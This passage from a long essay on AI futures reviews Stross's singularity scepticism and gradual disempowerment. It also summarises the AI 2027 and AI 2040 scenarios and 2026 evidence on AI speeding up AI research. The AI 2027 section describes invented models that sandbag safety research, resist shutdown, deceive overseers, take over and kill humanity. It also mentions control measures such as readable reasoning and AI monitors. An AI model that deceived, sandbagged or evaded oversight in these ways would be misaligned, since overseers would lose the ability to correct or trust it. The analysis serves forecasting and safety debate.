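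### Stross's own doubts

Stross did not expect *Accelerando* to come true. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Stross on Singularity* quotes Stross's complaint that readers of the novel kept taking him for a zealot who believed in an imminent singularity. He responded in 2011 with an essay called "Three Arguments Against the Singularity". It covered human-level AI, uploading minds and living in a simulation, according to *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011).

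He thought uploading might be possible but would set off enormous theological arguments. He predicted neither a hard nor a slow AI takeoff. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his alternative, a world of "increasingly solicitous machines" that sense what people need and respond. In an extract from the essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*, he says such a machine would treat its owner's needs as its own and have no self to put first. It might harm someone by accident, but he says it would be no more likely to make itself smarter for its own purposes than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away.

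This describes what customers would like to buy and assumes that engineers know how to make it, which the Hugging Face attack gives reason to doubt. Self-improvement also does not require a machine that wants to improve itself, since companies now use their models to help build the next ones. The prediction about caring machines has held up better. But such machines are no defence against gradual disempowerment, because people hand over their decisions most readily to a machine that looks after them well.

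Stross's politics suggest how he meant the novel's economics. In the 2011 essay he wrote that acting on libertarian economic theory would lead either to failure or to a "hellishly unpleasant" kind of feudalism. By November 2023 he was complaining, in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that rich technologists had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He said that novelists invent terrible machines because such machines make good settings, and that they do not want investors to spend billions building them. His complaint is much better evidence of how he wanted people to read such books than of where the technologists got their plans.

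### Different remedies for an indifferent system

The economy in *Accelerando* is indifferent to people because of competition, whereas a paperclip maximiser is indifferent because its goal leaves them out. Many participants in the economy care about somebody, but caring takes resources, and those who do less of it grow faster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a study that classifies AI risks, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than a single event. It concludes that much of the management of this risk has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

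Developers can guard against a single dangerous agent by testing for bad goals, watching for escape attempts and keeping a way to turn the system off. These safeguards would do little to prevent displacement if every system passed its tests and did its job. Effective safeguards could even speed it up, since companies will delegate more to AI they can trust. A halt of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares want would delay both dangers, but people would face the same competition if it ended.

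Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with measurement. Governments could track the share of GDP that goes to AI as distinct from labour and ordinary capital, how many large corporate decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to read. They could also tax AI revenue, require human approval for critical decisions and restrict what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the harder companies will try to get round it. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

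The two sets of remedies can also conflict. To keep a rogue AI from escaping, a government might want to monitor every large computer and be able to shut any of them down. That may be worth doing, but it gives more power to a state that may soon need its citizens less. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously would want courts, legislatures and foreign inspectors to check those powers, on terms settled while governments still depend on taxpayers and human soldiers.

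## AI 2027 and AI 2040: scenarios offered as forecasts and plans

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that dates nearly every step from the chatbots of 2025 to the end of human control. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, who gave no timetable for gradual disempowerment, they included dates so that people could check later who had been right, and they described their goal as "predictive accuracy". In July 2026, most of the same people published *AI 2040*, which sets out what they think governments should do instead.

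### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The group behind the scenario is called the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In it he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and models that reason step by step in text, though he also got many things wrong. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean was finishing a degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten rewrote their drafts in a livelier style.

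The AI 2027 team started from the present and wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and began again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and got comments from over a hundred people. They wrote the "race" ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending from the same starting point, which was harder because they were aiming for a particular result.

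A scenario whose writer always picks the most likely next event will probably reach its end too early. Suppose it has five steps, and each most likely takes four months but sometimes takes much longer, so that the average is seven. The scenario would end after 20 months, while the expected time is 35. The errors do not cancel out because a step can finish at most four months early but can overrun by years.

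### Runaway improvement

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that is a few months ahead of its rivals and wants AI that can do AI research. Spies working for China steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 and pass it to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. The scenario tracks the runaway self-improvement with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI.

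| Date in the story | System | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any person | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better at AI research than any person | 50 |

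The multipliers for research speed are much smaller than the size of the AI workforce would suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computer time and somebody still has to choose which ones to run. If coding took up three quarters of the time on a project, making it instant would speed the project up only fourfold.

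*AI 2027* accepts that the gains from runaway self-improvement eventually shrink. It argues that if ordinary research would run out of improvements after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would run out after about 18 to 37 days. It still expects the machines to be far more capable than people by then, which is a guess about how much room is left for better algorithms.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates limits on AI progress, such as chip supply, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory. Sceptics who take both seriously expect a long feedback cycle. In the scenario, OpenBrain avoids most of the delay because it mainly improves its software and needs no robot factories until its AI is superintelligent.

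### An indifferent machine

Agent-4 is the first AI in AI 2027 that is indifferent to people. OpenBrain succeeds in training its models to be helpful and honest, but later training that rewards success at long tasks gradually makes them less honest wherever graders cannot check. Habits that began as ways to finish tasks, such as gathering information and resources, become goals in themselves. By September 2027, Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and it cares about people's wishes about as much as most people care about those of insects.

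This goal is less strange than anything Mink wants in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it stays close to what OpenBrain rewarded. The authors still did not consider it likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving this kind of goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any specific guess about an AI's goals will probably be wrong.

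In AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself. This detail has come to look perceptive because, fifteen months after the scenario came out, some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack also put the group before their own runs, though they wanted little more than a passing score.

OpenBrain catches Agent-4 when Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of it and they get better at some safety research, as if they had been deliberately doing it badly. Other tests show the copies thinking a good deal about deception and takeover. None of this evidence is conclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After the safety team's memo leaks to the New York Times, a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into its two endings.

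### The race ending

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that hide the warning signs. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains influence by being extremely useful and very good at office politics and lobbying. The scenario deliberately avoids giving it hypnotic powers of persuasion. Agent-5 is superintelligent by December 2027, which the scenario describes as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

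In AI 2027, self-replicating industry arrives in 2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The robot economy would double in about a year without any trade with the human economy. AI 2027 compares this with a modern car factory, which makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. It adds that later machines might resemble an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Such machines would be close to Drexler's grey goo, but the story uses the slower robot economy.

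The American and Chinese AIs then jointly design a successor, Consensus-1. Both governments believe it will serve their people, but it serves the two AIs. By 2030 its factories fill the zones and much of the ocean, and people are in the way of an industry that keeps doubling. Consensus-1 has no reason to build around them, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, keeps scans of their brains and goes on with its research.

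### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain stops relying on Agent-4 and goes back to an older model. The new system, Safer-1, has to reason in readable text instead of the dense strings of numbers that Agent-3 and Agent-4 use. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but researchers can read its reasoning, so they can test which of many training methods work. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned, and by April they have Safer-4, which is superintelligent. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months. OpenBrain can accept even that delay only because the government has merged its American rivals into it, giving it five times DeepCent's computing power.

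The hopeful ending depends on luck about as much as the Sable story does, though here the luck is good. A few hundred researchers solve the alignment problem in a matter of months, and nobody can properly check that their solution still works for Safer-4. China's AI remains indifferent to people. It secretly makes a deal with the American AI to betray its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. Most people live well afterwards, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the machines. In a summary of an interview about *AI 2040*, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power".

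AI 2027 presents the slowdown as better than the race but does not recommend it as a plan. The slowdown is meant to show how people would most likely stay in control if they started from the same bad position.

### The forecast behind the dates

AI 2027 relies mainly on time horizons for its forecast up to March 2027, when an AI in the scenario can do any coding job at an AI company. METR measures a model's time horizon by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. Horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. According to AI 2027, if this trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person years.

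That result depends mostly on the assumption that the trend keeps speeding up. In early 2025 the best model's horizon at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 13 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that would take 52 months, until mid-2029. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, it would take about 30 months.

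In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published the best-known technical criticism of the model, aimed largely at this kind of curve. When every doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the total time cannot exceed ten times the first doubling. In the example above, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months wherever it starts, and starting from 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes would delay the working-year mark by only about five months. titotal objected that the authors had little evidence for this shape, and that a forecast should depend far more on how capable AI is today. He also found that their model had not produced the curve in their published graph.

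The curve's shape is defensible, because an AI that could do any task a person can do would have no longest task, so if such an AI is possible, its horizon must become infinite at some point. But a dated forecast depends on when the upward bend begins, which this argument does not establish. The authors accepted part of the criticism. In July 2025 they added a note that changes to the forecast had pushed the median back by a year and a half, while leaving 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced the graph, explaining that they had made a mistake in generating the original curve.

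*AI 2027* dates the events after March 2027 by estimating how long people working without AI would need to get from one milestone to the next, then dividing that time by how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need five years and AI makes research 20 times as fast, the step takes three months. If people would instead need ten years and AI makes research only ten times as fast, the step takes a year. Modest errors in the two estimates can therefore change the timeline a lot. *AI 2027* says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

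The title also caused confusion. In November 2025 the authors added that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI able to do most of the work people do. Their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 22% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Lifland's own median for an AI that outperforms the best coders was 2030. That was consistent with helping to write a story set in 2027, but someone who read only the story would not have guessed his median.

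### How the forecast has done

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had more or less happened by the end of September. Its writer called these the easiest predictions to verify. The AI Futures Project graded 2025 as a whole and found that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary estimate in July 2026 was about 75%.

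If progress had stayed at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the superintelligence that the scenario places in December 2027 would have arrived around May 2029. At 75%, it would have arrived in late 2028. These dates are rough, because the scenario's events speed up once AI does the research, and a world that never reached that stage would fall further and further behind the scenario.

The averages also combined very different results. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. But uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the work, was only 17% of the predicted level. This was a serious miss because the rest of the story depends on uplift.

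In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed them much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated, mainly from a new METR report on Anthropic, that AI had sped up AI progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. By this measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The percentages combine many predictions, while the November figure covers only AI's contribution to the speed of AI research, which is roughly the quantity on which the scenario had done worst. The figures therefore don't show that the world went from 75% of the scenario's pace to well over 100% between July and November. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly in 2026, or the two estimates come from methods too different to compare.

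The figure of 1.7 also differs from the multipliers in AI 2027 because it measures overall progress, while they cover only better algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal progress to algorithms and half to more computing power, so it counts a multiplier of 10 as an overall speed-up of about 5. By the same arithmetic, its multiplier of 3 in January 2027 is an overall speed-up of about 2. An overall speed-up of 1.7 in the autumn of 2026 is therefore ahead of the scenario. But the estimate is very uncertain, and at the low end of METR's range the world would be behind the scenario.

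### The November forecast

Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

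Even under the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the model was wrong, though it could be chance, and they have not yet worked out why the model was wrong.

They used the model again anyway, keeping only the simulated futures that match the new estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Fewer than 40 in 1,000 simulated futures would pass this filter, and those come from the extreme end of a model that its makers no longer fully trust. Also requiring the speed-up to have been about 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later.

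Their simpler methods give somewhat later dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated give late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI helps them give the middle of 2028. The agreement between these methods counts for less because they share much of their evidence, a good deal of which comes from one company. The authors also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

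In about a year and a half, the group moved its dates more than a year later and then moved them earlier again. Forecasters should change their minds in response to evidence, but changes this large suggest that nobody should plan around a single date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends using such forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for. A government can prepare for an attack on Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. The report also recommends that independent groups stress-test influential models, as titotal did unofficially.

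### AI 2040 and the verified slowdown

Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasts are often of little use to governments because they do not show how a decision would change the outcome. *AI 2040* tries to show this for one large decision. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's announcement calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum credits the scenario to Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander wrote parts of it but is not a named author.

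Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal would work. The two governments do not trust each other, so each has to be able to check the other:

1. They take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few factories in the world can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use enormous amounts of power. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
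3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.

The governments then set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they hold it for some years at about the level of the best human experts. Companies keep these AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The AIs work on alignment and do most white-collar jobs, while the economy roughly doubles every year. Each citizen receives a dividend that starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later. The dividend grows 64-fold while the economy grows about fourfold, so most of the increase must come from tying the dividend to the production of computing power.

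Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to run ordinary policy. The plan ends in a limited form of the handover that Amodei called a terrible idea. AI 2040 argues that by then the larger danger would come from people, who might launch a coup or a war.

They do not want the slowdown to last much longer than this. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse after a decade or two, and better chips and algorithms would eventually allow someone to train a dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. A country could also have hidden 1.5% of its computing power. For a country with ten million chips, that would be 150,000, not far short of the 200,000 that Sable ran on. They calculate that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to produce an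 intelligence explosion. The deal's safety therefore depends on another forecast of how fast AI can improve itself, a kind of forecast their model had just got wrong in November.

### Judging a plan

*AI 2040* makes a recommendation, so it would not be mistaken merely because no treaty existed in 2030, as a forecast of one would be. It would be mistaken if following it would not work or if a better course were available.

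AI 2040 assumes that America makes only good choices, but it tries to depict everyone else realistically. Its plan therefore includes conditional predictions. It predicts that China would accept the deal if an American president offered it, because China is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. It also predicts that inspectors would find nearly all the chips if they searched. Critics can fairly dispute these predictions. The objection that no American government would be so wise does not show that the plan is bad, though it does affect how much hope anyone should place in it.

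Most of the published objections concern politics. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that American leaders would have to believe in a race to superintelligence by 2028 and connect it with China policy, which most politicians treat as a separate subject. The reader also thought a government this alarmed would take over the AI companies, and was surprised that the scenario does not consider this. The omission is odd, because the slowdown in *AI 2027* depends on something close to a government takeover.

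Paul Roetzer of SmarterX finds the opening years of the story believable but doubts that its plan is the viable one. The candidates in the story's 2028 election also discuss alternatives, including a plan to compete with China through an American-led coalition. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suspected that much of the text was too "out there" to persuade policymakers. The authors seem to have shared this worry, since they moved their account of how people would divide up the galaxies to an epilogue.

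Other objections concern how AI might develop. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted more discussion of a world in which self-improvement stalls. The treaty would then delay useful technology for little benefit, although the ordinary competition that worries Kulveit and colleagues would continue. A more dangerous possibility is that a small laboratory finds a way to build superintelligence without huge numbers of chips. Inspectors who count chips would miss it.

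The hardest objection to answer comes from a later forecast by the same group. When *AI 2040* came out, Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The plan called for a deal in the late 2020s, and the equipment for monitoring data centres would take a year or two to get ready. Four months later, the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that is right, the monitoring equipment the treaty relies on may not be ready in time. The November update therefore asks for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards, so companies would have to stop before anyone could fully check whether their rivals had stopped too.

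## The 2026 dispute over whether AI research is accelerating itself

For decades nobody could test Good's argument against data, because AI did hardly any AI research. Now it does a lot, and the people who study the results disagree about whether runaway self-improvement has begun. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates, largely because of one METR report from inside Anthropic. Thirteen days after that report, OpenAI published figures that showed a much smaller change.

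### A model of the runaway

In his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky turned Good's argument into a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra ability a mind gets back when it works on building better minds. He wanted each side to write its answer as a curve, so that everyone could see which past events counted against it.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a curve that many recent modellers have used. Let A stand for AI capability. When AI does the research,

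dA/dt = k × A^r,

where dA/dt is how fast A is growing and k is a constant. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(r − 1), so it rises with A if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for A to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 70 months |
| 1 | The same | 120 months |
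| 0.8 | 15% longer | 242 months |

With r = 1.2, the doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on. As with the *AI 2027* curve that titotal criticised, the total time approaches a limit, here about 93 months, when A becomes infinite in the model. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something would stop the process first, and the important question is how far A gets before then.

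The value of r depends on two opposing effects. In the models Ord reviews, A often measures efficiency, or how much AI labour a company gets from each chip, so doubling A doubles the AI workforce. Because the extra workers partly duplicate each other's work, this might raise research output by only 52%. Easy ideas also run out, so the same output might produce a growth rate 24% lower than before. Together, these effects would multiply the growth rate by 1.52 × 0.76, or about 1.15, so growth would be 15% faster and the next doubling would take 13% less time.

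In symbols, r = 1 + λ − β. The duplication effect is λ, which would be 1 if twice as many researchers produced twice as much, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The example has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. If β were 0.8, r would be 0.8 and growth would slow down. The model therefore already includes diminishing returns, and progress runs away only if λ is larger than β.

Strictly, this describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. Ord treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer. But the best-developed mathematics therefore covers growth in the number of workers, not the improvement in minds that Good and Chalmers wrote about.

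### Computers, slow experiments and stubborn tasks

Limited computing power can lower r. The AI workforce in the model grows without any new chips, but researchers also need chips for experiments. If most of the extra workers ended up waiting for chips, doubling the workforce might raise output by only 23%. Since 1.23 × 0.76 is about 0.93, which is below 1, growth would then slow with every doubling, even though the AI researchers were as capable as before. Better algorithms also let some experiments use less computing power, which would recover part of the loss.

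Slow experiments have a different effect, which Ord describes using "generation time", the time it takes to use one AI system to build the next. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, A cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large each improvement is. But A could still grow a great deal before that minimum slowed it. If each doubling requires one new model, no model takes less than a month to build, and r = 1.2, the minimum starts to slow growth only after A has doubled 18 times, to about 260,000 times its starting value. Ord also shows that growth can stay faster than exponential for ever without heading towards infinity at a fixed date, a possibility the usual equation leaves out.

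Tasks that AI does badly can also hold back everything else, as they do in *AI 2027*. If AI does nine tenths of a project ten times as fast as people did, the tenth left to people takes up more than half the time. In its September account of its own research, OpenAI expected the least automatable tasks to take up more and more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, with computing power as another limit. Runaway self-improvement therefore requires AI to keep getting better at the tasks it does worst.

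### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their account in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. What they saw included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key staff.

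The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

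METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times its old rate, the figure the AI Futures Project used.

The 80% is the least certain of these numbers. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had tested how well different curves predicted data not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such an invention can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

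The result also depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

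Anthropic had been more cautious earlier in the year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. By September Anthropic had still not claimed a sustained doubling, though its card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR reviewed Anthropic's public August risk report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

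Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a real danger, but a company about to sell shares would have wanted to protect its trade secrets anyway.

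METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. Mother Jones reports that a co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, which METR disclosed. METR also acknowledged that its estimate might be too high, because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate might instead be too low if further automation speeds up progress more than METR allowed for.

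### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, discloses more about its data and reports more modest results. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch's own estimate of progress since late 2024 was 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, which is far less than double.

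This was despite heavy use of AI by OpenAI's researchers. In May they averaged the equivalent of half an eight-hour agent shift each per day, and by October they averaged 5.7 shifts. At list prices, the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day, and one in ten researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day.

The 16.4 points are an average over more than a year, but most of the extra AI labour came in the last few months, and some of what those agents did will only show up in later models. We therefore can't conclude from the average that 11 times as much AI labour increased speed by 17%, or infer much about how fast OpenAI was moving in October.

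OpenAI also estimated how often agents finished research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for all of the increase.

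Most of the important ideas still came from people. Choosing what to try may therefore be one of the tasks that are hard to automate, though AI now plays some part in it. Researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the report, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) mentions one researcher who had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change.

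### Why the two companies' figures differ

The two headline figures use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, while OpenAI's 14-point baseline comes from Epoch. If Anthropic was behind for a while and then caught up, its pace could double without the frontier moving any faster. OpenAI's comparison, by contrast, makes any acceleration look smaller, because Epoch's baseline period overlaps with the period OpenAI wanted to test. Anthropic may also be getting more out of its agents than OpenAI is.

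The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Throughout that period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic came to account for a larger share of the revenue.

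Researchers' impressions of their productivity do not settle the matter. Anthropic staff using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the Slack polls behind this figure very weak evidence, and in May it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing.

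It had good reason to be careful. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a trial METR published in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks with AI randomly allowed or forbidden. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

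OpenAI asked 101 research staff a more revealing question: what would their teams give up for three months to keep their agents? The median answer was 40% of the team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, a team willing to lose 40% of its members would have to think agents raised its output by about two thirds. A team that thought agents raised its output twelvefold should be willing to lose about nine people in ten. People may not like trading away colleagues, even hypothetically, and these answers come from a different company, but they still suggest that the 12-fold figure is far too high for a whole team. Staff were also willing to give up a smaller share of computing power than of people, which hints that chips may be scarcer than labour.

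Even a large, real gain in individual productivity would speed up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. It thinks the AI Futures Project's model would require them to work about eight times as fast.

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, checks for acceleration using public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms rather than companies' private data. As of August, they found that AI was speeding up some fields more than others, and that the record for algorithms showed no appreciable acceleration. This puzzled them because another group had used a simple model and very little computing power to improve on the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried. Companies may keep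 their most valuable improvements secret, but academics also have good models and strong reasons to publish what they find.

### The case for preparing now

On 28 September, more than 20 researchers published a joint warning, "What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?" They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. All wrote in a personal capacity. According to Alina Maria Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

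GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, an official summary, bases its argument mostly on the number of researchers. It says that only thousands of people now do AI research, but a company with expert-level AI could run the equivalent of millions more, which would help build better successors. In the growth model, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 63 times as fast if λ, the exponent on labour, were 0.6, but only eight times as fast if it were 0.3. Even an eightfold speed-up would fit eight years of progress into one, so the initial jump could matter enormously whether or not growth kept accelerating afterwards.

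According to Bradley Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Hinton and his co-authors accept that limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent such an explosion. But they argue that these obstacles may not be enough, and that governments would have very little time to respond once an explosion started.

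They want governments to find out what is happening by placing auditors inside the leading companies and making those companies report how much research AI does and how fast capabilities are growing. They also want governments to be able to slow or stop the acceleration, using safety requirements, a limit on how fast capabilities can grow, isolated networks for AI research, and international agreements backed by verification tools prepared in advance. Finally, they want governments to prepare for the effects, including by making emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological attacks, mass unemployment and loss of control.

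The reporting requirements are the easiest to support because, even if the sceptics are right, the reports would provide evidence of it. A speed limit would be harder to design because a regulator would have to choose a measure of capability, and the current dispute shows how much depends on that choice.

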